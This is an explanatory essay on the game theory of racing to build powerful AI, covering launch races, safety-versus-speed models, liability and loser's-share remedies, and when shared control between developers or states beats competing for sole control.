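# Sharing control of powerful AI: the incentives of developers and states during rapid progress

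## What sharing control means and why fast progress raises the stakes

Two leading AI developers, whether companies or governments, might each be close to a system that would give whoever controls it a large economic or military advantage. Each could rush to launch first and keep the advantage for itself, or the two could slow down, give safety work time to catch up, and share control of what they eventually launch. Which choice is better for each developer depends on how dangerous rushing is, how much the winner gains, how bad each considers a rival's success to be, and whether either can trust the other to keep an agreement.

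*Powerful AI* is AI capable enough to provide an advantage of that size. A *principal* is a person, company or state that an AI system acts for, and *alignment* means making a system reliably pursue what the people directing it intend. In a *launch race*, each party hurries to deploy powerful AI because the first to do so gains most. *Pacing* means limiting the speed of capability progress so that safety work can keep up. A *disaster* is an event, such as humans losing control of AI, that ends every party's payoffs, including the race winner's.

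### What counts as shared control

Under shared control, two or more principals each have a binding say over what a powerful AI does, meaning a say that the others cannot simply override. Two companies might build a system that takes no major action without approval from both, or one that pursues a goal they wrote together and neither can rewrite alone. An advisory seat does not count, because one company can object and the other can still go ahead. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger have proposed sharing control as a way to ease races. A party with a guaranteed say in the result has less to lose by finishing second.

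Sharing profits or access is weaker than sharing control. A company can promise a rival 30% of the income from its AI and still decide alone what the AI does, including whether it helps the company evade that promise. Customers who rent a model can use it for their own purposes, but the owner trains it, can alter it or cut off access, and can keep a stronger version for internal use.

Two developers can also slow down together while each keeps full control of its own systems. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement concerns this kind of joint slowdown. It gives safety research more time, but it doesn't settle who will control powerful AI when the slowdown ends, so each developer still wants to be ahead at that point.

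A slowdown is also hard to define. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company post from September, reports that in August OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers increased such training on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop and left the total nearly unchanged.

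### The critical period

The choice between racing and sharing control matters most while AI is speeding up AI research and choices about speed and control are hard to reverse, which may be called the *critical period*. This period could end in recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines in *When AI builds itself* as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic adds that nobody has reached this point and that it is not inevitable.

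*Updates from METR report* (Tom Davidson, 2026) describes a three-stage feedback loop that drives the period of rapid progress. More capable models supply more research labour, which raises total research effort unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. More effort then yields more capable models, and the loop repeats. If each turn makes the next one faster even with computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself. If any stage is weak, research speeds up once and then settles at the higher speed.

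Even a one-time boost to the pace of progress makes the same lead in time a larger lead in capability. Suppose one developer follows exactly the same path as another, six months behind. The capability gap between them is whatever the leader achieves in six months, which at the old pace is half a year of progress. If AI assistance doubles the pace, the same six-month lead amounts to what used to be a year of progress, and if it quadruples the pace, two years.

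Whether such a gap would let the leader dominate everyone else is disputed. A *decisive strategic advantage* is one large enough to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the next step up in capability would ever be enough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) On their view, a developer might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15, and rivals have ways to keep the gap from growing that large. They can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's. A state can steal the leader's model, since AI companies reach only about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity. A state that expects to be dominated can also resort to sabotage or missile strikes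 on data centres.

These are good reasons to doubt that the winner takes everything, but they offer little comfort, because fast progress makes a fifteen-level gap easier to open and gives a frightened rival less time to decide whether to attack.

### How fast AI research is accelerating

The best outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic let METR's staff study its internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interview about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025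 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), notes that METR also found nothing in sight that would hold back further acceleration.

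The ratio is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 once METR includes models from other developers, a point that Lorica (2026) also stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, so competition between developers is already limiting what the public can learn about it.

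Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration beginning in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. METR's baseline begins at about the same time, so the newer speed-up is largely in addition to the older one.

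In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18 with estimates of how often the agents succeed without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned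 that part of the rise could reflect better delegation, since its researchers may have changed what they hand over.

Agents remain weakest at the research tasks that are hardest to grade. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment, though one had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR tested public models on one such task, designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

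There is therefore good evidence of a doubling in speed on checkable tasks at one company, but a loop that accelerates by itself is still a conjecture. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion. The METR findings convinced him that more capable models supply far more research labour than he had thought, and that computing power is not yet a tight constraint. It could still become one, and he thinks the question of runaway acceleration "could go either way". Even without runaway acceleration, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that the world could handle that.

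Rivals also have reason to worry that a developer's public reports understate its progress. METR concluded that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated how much acceleration was under way. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Competitors and foreign governments don't have the months of privileged access that METR had, so they have to guess at Anthropic's progress.

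### Why developers who want to slow down may still race

In the same months, the people in charge were calling for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow capability progress, while METR was still at work in his company. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at the same time as his company published its figures on acceleration. Hypocrisy could explain this, but game theory offers two other explanations, and they lead to quite different advice.

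Both rest on the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each party does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to set out the view of those who favour racing (A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the order of the numbers matters):

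| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. The only equilibrium is therefore that both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing underrate its dangers, and they cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes an agreement to slow down more valuable, but racing is still the better choice for each side, since 1 is more than 0. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state can use deterrence and offers of cooperation to influence whether its rival races.

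The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks the prisoner's dilemma may make the situation look harder than it is. In his example a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it alone rushes to build superintelligent AI, at 60% if its rival gets there first, and at 10% if neither rushes. He assigns no values to the outcomes, so suppose that each country values a world led by itself at 10, a world led by its rival at 4, a world in which neither dominates at 7, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that when both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected payoffs are then:

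| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6.3, 6.3 | 1.6, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1.6 | 3.3, 3.3 |

If one country races, the other still does best by racing too, because it gets 3.3 instead of 1.6. But if one country slows down, the other now does best by slowing down as well, because it gets 6.3 instead of 5. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The game has two equilibria, one where both countries slow down and one where both race. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other, so a government may cause a race by announcing that its rival is bound to race.

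The outcome depends on what a party gets by racing alone while its rival holds back. With the values above, if the risk of a lone rush were 20%, racing alone would be worth 8. That is more than mutual restraint could yield even if it removed all danger, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Each party's beliefs about the risk matter as much as the actual risk. Carlsmith points out that a party that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever the others do and will see no benefit in a joint slowdown. Neither table describes that party, and no assurance that its rival will hold back will change its decision.

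Both tables also treat a race that may last years as a single decision. Models that follow a race over time use a *hazard rate*, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is 2% a year, a world that has avoided disaster for nine years still faces a 2% chance in the tenth, and the chance of a disaster within the ten years is about 18%.

### Companies and states

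The players are developers and states. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their Chinese competitors build the systems. The governments of the United States and China can regulate, fund or take over that work, and each watches the other. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

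A company that loses a launch race loses customers and its investors' money, but the courts still protect it and its staff can find other work. A state that loses may fear for its independence, so it may accept a risk of disaster that would be absurd to take for market share. However, a company's owners profit from an early launch while the whole population bears the danger. A government has at least some reason to consider the losses of everyone within its borders.

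The larger difference is who can enforce an agreement. A government can order two companies in its country to slow down and punish either one for cheating, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint. No authority can do the same to the United States and China, which have to rely on treaties, inspections and threats. Carlsmith doubts that a world government strong enough to do better would be desirable, because concentrating so much power is dangerous.

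Competition between companies and competition between states intensify each other. AI companies cite the race with China when they argue against rules at home. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which opposed restrictions on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the American position. Restraint between companies is therefore hard to maintain without some restraint between states.

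Most other states cannot build frontier AI systems, but an AI disaster would harm them too. A few have leverage because frontier AI depends on advanced chips, whose narrow supply chain runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands. In return for their cooperation, these few could demand a say in how powerful AI is used.

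## How a race to launch first leads careful parties to take risks

A developer in a launch race also has to decide how much testing and other safety work to skip in order to finish sooner. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this decision in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and economists who study AI races still build on their work.

In the model, each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the top score builds powerful AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*, or how much worse it rates a rival's safe success than its own. At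 e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

### Why a careful leader cuts corners

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can still win, but only by dropping its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth just under s − D to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its AI turns out safe. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

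s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 where D/e exceeds 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. With a lead of D = 0.2, it produces these results:

| Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster | Value to the runner-up of either choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
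| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

In every row, the leader would prefer to take full precautions, and it always wins. It accepts an 80% chance of disaster in the first row only because the runner-up would accept an even higher chance to stop the leader from winning.

The size of the lead matters as much as the enmity, e. If e is only 0.2 but the lead shrinks to 0.02, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, so even rivals on fairly good terms take enormous risks when they are nearly level. Fast progress helps in one way, since a lead of a few months then gives the leader more room for caution.

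A binding promise to share the winnings has the same effect as lowering enmity (e). Suppose e = 1 and the winner must give a third of the prize to the loser. The loser then gets half as much as the winner, as it would if e were 0.5, and the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If the winner must give up four-ninths, the loser gets 80% as much as the winner. This is equivalent to e = 0.2, at which the leader can take every precaution.

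*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* analyses a related pledge, in which firms commit to donate a large part of any extreme profits to socially good causes. This reduces what a firm loses if a rival wins. But by the formula above, the pledge wouldn't help a firm with e = 1 unless the firm valued those causes, because the winner's smaller prize would still leave the loser with nothing. A share of the profits also wouldn't reassure a government that fears what a rival would do with powerful AI.

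### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little. They then compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

The first case takes one step to solve. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n equal teams. Gain and cost balance at s = μ/(en). With μ = 1, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

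| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case in the table, less enmity lowers the risk and more teams raise it. Where capabilities are public, more teams raise the risk because the top two tend to be closer in capability. The effect of adding teams can reverse when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among five is rarely weak.

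Surprisingly, ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that cannot see a rival close behind sets its precautions for an average race. I would not base a policy on this result. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the model fixes each team's safety effort once, whereas a laboratory's leaders might greatly increase it if they learned that their current work could be catastrophic. If so, knowing more about one's own progress could make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. In any case, developers who compare scores on public benchmarks are no longer ignorant of each other's progress.

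### When firms race at a loss

The 2013 model takes each team's capability as given, so teams don't have to fund safety from a limited budget. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources, such as money and staff, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI.

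When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose five firms race, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Even the winner expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if the others race, a firm that stays out still faces the risk of disaster and expects −60. Joining with a one-in-five chance of winning raises its expected payoff to −60 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = −52. Dziuda gave the same reasoning in an interview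 with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The argument fails if the firm's own entry adds much danger. In this example, staying out is better if joining raises the chance of disaster from 60% to more than about 67%. A small entrant can tell itself that its presence makes no difference, but this is much less plausible for one of two or three leading developers.

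Bueno de Mesquita offers the model as an explanation of why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds every firm relieves each one of the pressure to cut safety, so a firm may want the rule out of self-interest. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because the firms spend enough of them on safety. This is a reason not to treat limits on computing power as a remedy in every case.

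The effect of the number of competitors is less settled than these results suggest. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that additional competitors do increase the danger when each new laboratory brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. In Gan's main scenario, two racing laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50% and face a 75% chance, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and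 face an 81% chance.

These percentages depend on assumptions that Gan chose to illustrate the problem. One is the 75% figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In all the models, going from one developer to two creates the danger, but the models differ on how adding a fifth changes it.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

It seems natural to expect that developers will hold back if the possible disaster is bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they won't. Two players are both able to launch powerful AI, at a cost of I. With probability p the AI is safe, the first to launch gets a prize V, and the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − p there is a disaster that costs each player C, whichever of them launched. The payoffs are:

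- launching first: pV − (1 − p)C − I
- letting the rival launch: −(1 − p)C

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Launching first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large C is. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

If p = 0.5, I = 10, C = 100 and V = 60, launching first is worth 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, and letting the rival launch is worth −50. The player therefore launches, expecting to lose 30. If the disaster is ten times worse, the values are −480 and −500, and launching is still better by 20. A player would rather let the rival go first if the prize is below 20. When C = 100, launching has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 120. Between 20 and 120, which Tan calls the *suicide region*, players launch at an expected loss to avoid coming second. When C rises to 1,000, the top of the region moves from 120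 to 1,020 and the bottom stays at 20.

Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. The destruction a nuclear war would cause is therefore a reason to wait rather than strike, and the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the deterrent. In the AI race as Tan describes it, a player that waits is exposed to the same disaster as one that launches.

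Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have an even stronger reason to launch. Suppose a player believes that its own launch would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. The disaster terms no longer cancel, and launching first reduces the expected loss by a tenth of C, or 10 when C = 100. That covers the cost of launching, so this player would go first even if the prize were worth nothing to it. Its reason to launch first gets stronger the worse it expects a disaster to be. Tan reads the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as versions of this argument, since each has justified competing at the frontier by the danger of leaving it to others, though they cannot all be the safest. If a player believes that its rival is more careful, the same arithmetic favours waiting.

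A *warning shot*, a limited accident that alerts everyone to the danger, could stop the race, although Tan's model implies that it would also fail. The accident leads players to expect a larger C, which has cancelled out, but it can also lower p, and with it their chance of collecting the prize. If it convinced both players that a launch had only a 10% chance of being safe, launching first in the example would be worth 6 − 90 − 10 = −94 and letting the rival launch would be worth −90, so each would rather let the other go first.

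The cancellation itself depends on a stronger assumption, which is that the rival is going to launch anyway. If neither launches, there is no disaster and no prize, and each gets 0. Adding that possibility to the original figures, and giving each player an even chance of being first when both launch, produces this table:

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −50, −30 |
| **A launches** | −30, −50 | −40, −40 |

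A does better by launching if B launches, but the disaster is large enough that A does better by waiting if B waits. This is a stag hunt, and one of its two equilibria is for both to wait. In the suicide region, a party therefore launches only because it fears that its rival will. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that at high risk a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Tan replies to this kind of objection that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival is accelerating and no one can change that.

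A better reason to expect the bad equilibrium is that waiting has to end. Suppose both players wait until safety research has raised p to 0.9. Launching first is then worth 54 − 10 − 10 = 34 and coming second is worth −10, so somebody will launch. Each player would rather launch a little earlier than come second. Once both expect that, each wants to launch earlier still, and the expected launch date gradually moves back towards the time when p was 0.5. Tan predicts a similar effect from inspections, which would calm the race while both sides were far from a usable system but set off a sprint once one side saw that the other was close. A slowdown that leaves the whole prize to whoever launches first when it ends is therefore unstable, even if both sides comply with it today.

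In Gan's model, a player that waits does reduce the danger, so the shared loss no longer cancels completely. Each laboratory's research adds to the common hazard. If one of three equal laboratories slows down, it removes up to a third of the danger, but it alone loses ground. It therefore gives the disaster some weight in its decision, but too little. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the hazard by 33 times as much as the three would require if they decided together. In the main scenario, racing laboratories get through the period of most rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%.

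Gan also estimates how much of this gap comes from the prize for being early and how much from laboratories ignoring the danger they impose on each other. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%, closing 91% of the gap, even though each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others. But if the laboratories first took full account of that danger, removing the prize for speed afterwards would close only 39%. Each cause makes the other worse, so a remedy for either one helps. Averaging the two results attributes 65% of the gap to the prize for speed, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

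### Liability and a share for the loser

Tan proposes a remedy for each. A regulator could charge only the player that launches an unsafe AI. The charge appears in only one of the two payoffs, so it doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it should be twice the loss a disaster causes each player. In the example, the charge would be 200. A player would then launch only for a prize of at least 220, the point at which launching is worthwhile for the two players together. Much smaller charges also help. At a prize of 60, any charge above 40 makes waiting the better choice.

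Nobody could collect the money after a real catastrophe, so Tan would have developers deposit it in advance and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This is a sensible fix, but it changes the incentive, because in the equations a developer pays when its AI is unsafe, not when it lacks a certificate. The two incentives are equivalent only if certifiers can tell which systems are unsafe, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Tan accepts that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and expects liability to work best against severe accidents that people survive. A government could at least demand deposits from its own companies, though not from a rival state.

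The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. In the example, giving the loser about 45% has the same effect as the charge of 200. If the prize is split equally, neither player has any reason to go first, however large the prize is. A worse disaster requires a larger share for the loser, but never more than half.

### Whether losing is as bad as a disaster

In Tan's equations, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, while the victim of a disaster loses C. But Tan also writes of the "certain doom" of whoever comes second, and Armstrong and colleagues' worst cases have e = 1. Suppose, then, that the loser of a safe race loses 60, as much as the winner gains. Letting the rival launch is now worth −80 instead of −50. Launching while the rival waits is still worth −30, and mutual waiting is still worth 0, so it remains an equilibrium for both to wait.

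*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, generalises the point. Two parties can sustain a mutual pause if the chance of disaster is above W/(W + C), where W is the value of winning and C is again how bad a disaster would be. This threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance must exceed 50%, and if it is nine times as bad, the chance need only exceed 10%.

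Fear of losing still matters because it means a player needs more trust in its rival before waiting. With the original figures, a player should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to wait too. If the loser of a safe race loses 60, that threshold rises to about 45%. A government that expects defeat to mean subjugation may never be sure enough to wait, even though it would gladly accept a mutual pause it could rely on.

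Coming second may usually be much better than a disaster. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the second country a positive payoff because it can adopt the technology once the first has developed it. Cooperation then becomes more stable when the countries believe that the downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a winner could dominate everyone else, and if they are right, coming second would be less harmful.

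Coming second can even be an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition may lead firms to deploy too early, but may also lead them to wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experiments. Waiting for those lessons makes sense if an accident would leave the second firm in business, but not if it would end everyone's payoffs.

For two companies in the same country, e is probably well below 1, since the loser's staff can use the winner's products. This lowers the risk that a leader has to take, but the risk can still be high if the race is close enough. Between states, e may be much higher. The risk a government takes depends on what its officials believe a rival would do with a victory, even if they are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of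 losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

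## When a share of control is worth more than a chance at all of it

If two rivals agree in advance to split whatever powerful AI brings, neither has to win. But each must give up its chance of taking everything, so it will agree only if it values a secure share more than that chance.

### Half for certain, or a gamble on the whole

Suppose sole control of powerful AI is worth 1 to each of two parties, and that losing the race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. If both pace, they share control equally and the chance of disaster is 10%. If either one races, there is no sharing and the chance of disaster is 30%. A party that races alone wins 90% of the time, and if both race, each wins half the time. The payoffs then depend on how much half of control is worth:

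| | Half is worth 0.5 | Half is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace and share | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| The party races alone | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| The party paces alone | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If half of the control is worth 0.5, a party does better by racing than by pacing, whether its rival paces (0.63 against 0.45) or races (0.35 against 0.07). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 0.35, although sharing would have given each of them 0.45.

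If half of the control is worth 0.9, sharing has an expected value of 0.81 for each party, compared with 0.63 for racing while the rival paces. The game is then a stag hunt, and a party will pace if it is confident enough that its rival will too. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability q, pacing is worth 0.81q + 0.07(1 − q) and racing is worth 0.63q + 0.35(1 − q), so pacing is better when q is above about 61%.

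The game changes from one kind to the other when half of control is worth 0.7. If half is worth less than about 0.39, a party wouldn't want a deal, because it would prefer both parties racing to both sharing control.

A deal can also hold when half of the control is worth only half as much as full control. For that, racing must carry more than a 50% risk of disaster, or a lone racer must win less than 64% of the time. Discovering a secret race early would lower the lone racer's chance of winning, since the rival could then start racing too.

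### Why half might be worth nearly the whole

Most people would take a million dollars over a coin flip for two million, because the second million would change their lives less than the first. The engineer Eric Drexler applies this reasoning to AI. In his conference talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he asked what would happen to conflict over resources if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many. A 2024 essay with the same title sets out the argument step by step. The word "Paretotopian" comes from economics, where a change is Pareto-preferred if somebody gains and nobody loses.

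The essay measures value on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of resources adds the same amount. Two parties start with half the world's resources each. If AI increases the total by only 50%, a party that ends up with 90% of the new total gains almost two and a half times as much value as one that ends up with half. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party with 90% gains less than 10% more value than it would with half. Fighting over the split could destroy everything, so when growth is that large, the extra gain isn't worth the risk.

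The same scale gives the value of half compared with the whole, counting only what a party gains over its present position:

| Growth in total resources | Value of half, if the whole is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| 5 times | 0.70 |
| 10 times | 0.77 |
| 1,000 times | 0.91 |

In the worked example, roughly fivefold growth is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In these figures, a disaster is no worse than the status quo. A lower, more realistic value for disaster would favour sharing even more, because racing triples the risk.

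Drexler's argument depends on the parties seeing the growth coming and choosing once, before it happens. Someone living on $100,000 a year cares a great deal about reaching $100 million and fairly little about getting $200 million instead. But a party that already has its half of the new wealth can still double its holdings by seizing the rest, and on a logarithmic scale that doubling is worth as much as a doubling today. Sharing is therefore easiest to agree on before anyone is rich, and the agreement has to bind the parties afterwards.

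### Why it might be worth much less

Some things people want from power don't increase as total resources grow. If a government mainly wants to rank above its rival, a thousandfold increase in resources, shared equally, leaves the two level, as before. Drexler accepts that status limits his argument and that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". He thinks abundance somewhat eases the problem of status, since everyone can have a high standard of living even when gaps in wealth are large.

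Fear of domination is a more serious obstacle. A share is worth less to a party that doubts it can keep it. Suppose half of control is worth 0.9 while the arrangement lasts. If a party thinks there is more than a 22% chance that its partner will one day seize everything, the share is worth less than 0.7 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Drexler maintains that defences can make each side secure even when resources are unequal, but he leaves the demonstration for elsewhere. His case needs that demonstration more than any other, because a government with high enmity towards its rival will worry mainly about being dominated.

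Values can also conflict in ways that more resources do not fix. The online essay *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* distinguishes ethical views by how the best achievable value varies with resources. On some views, that value has no upper limit. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, and is neutral about risk, would use every additional galaxy, and so would value half the resources about half as much as all of them.

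Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, and a rich world could supply all three, but people could still disagree completely about what to do with them. *Convergence and Compromise*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that such goods are useful for almost any goal. If one group wants a practice abolished everywhere and another wants it to flourish, dividing territory can't give each group half of what it wants.

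A company's owners mostly want money, which has diminishing returns, so half of the control is probably worth well over half as much to the company as all of it. For a state that sees its rival as a threat to its survival, the value of half depends mainly on how secure the sharing arrangement is.

### Is the real race a prisoner's dilemma?

Abraham and colleagues named their RAND report after the prisoner's dilemma, but their model can also produce a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half.

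Accelerating while the rival holds back raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also subtracts c from the country's payoff. If the gain is larger than c, both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. When the rival is already accelerating, c cancels out, as the disaster term does in Tan's model, so no country holds back alone.

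If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.1, the gain is 3.2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c = 2 and a stag hunt when c = 5. In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it is at least 64% sure that its rival will too.

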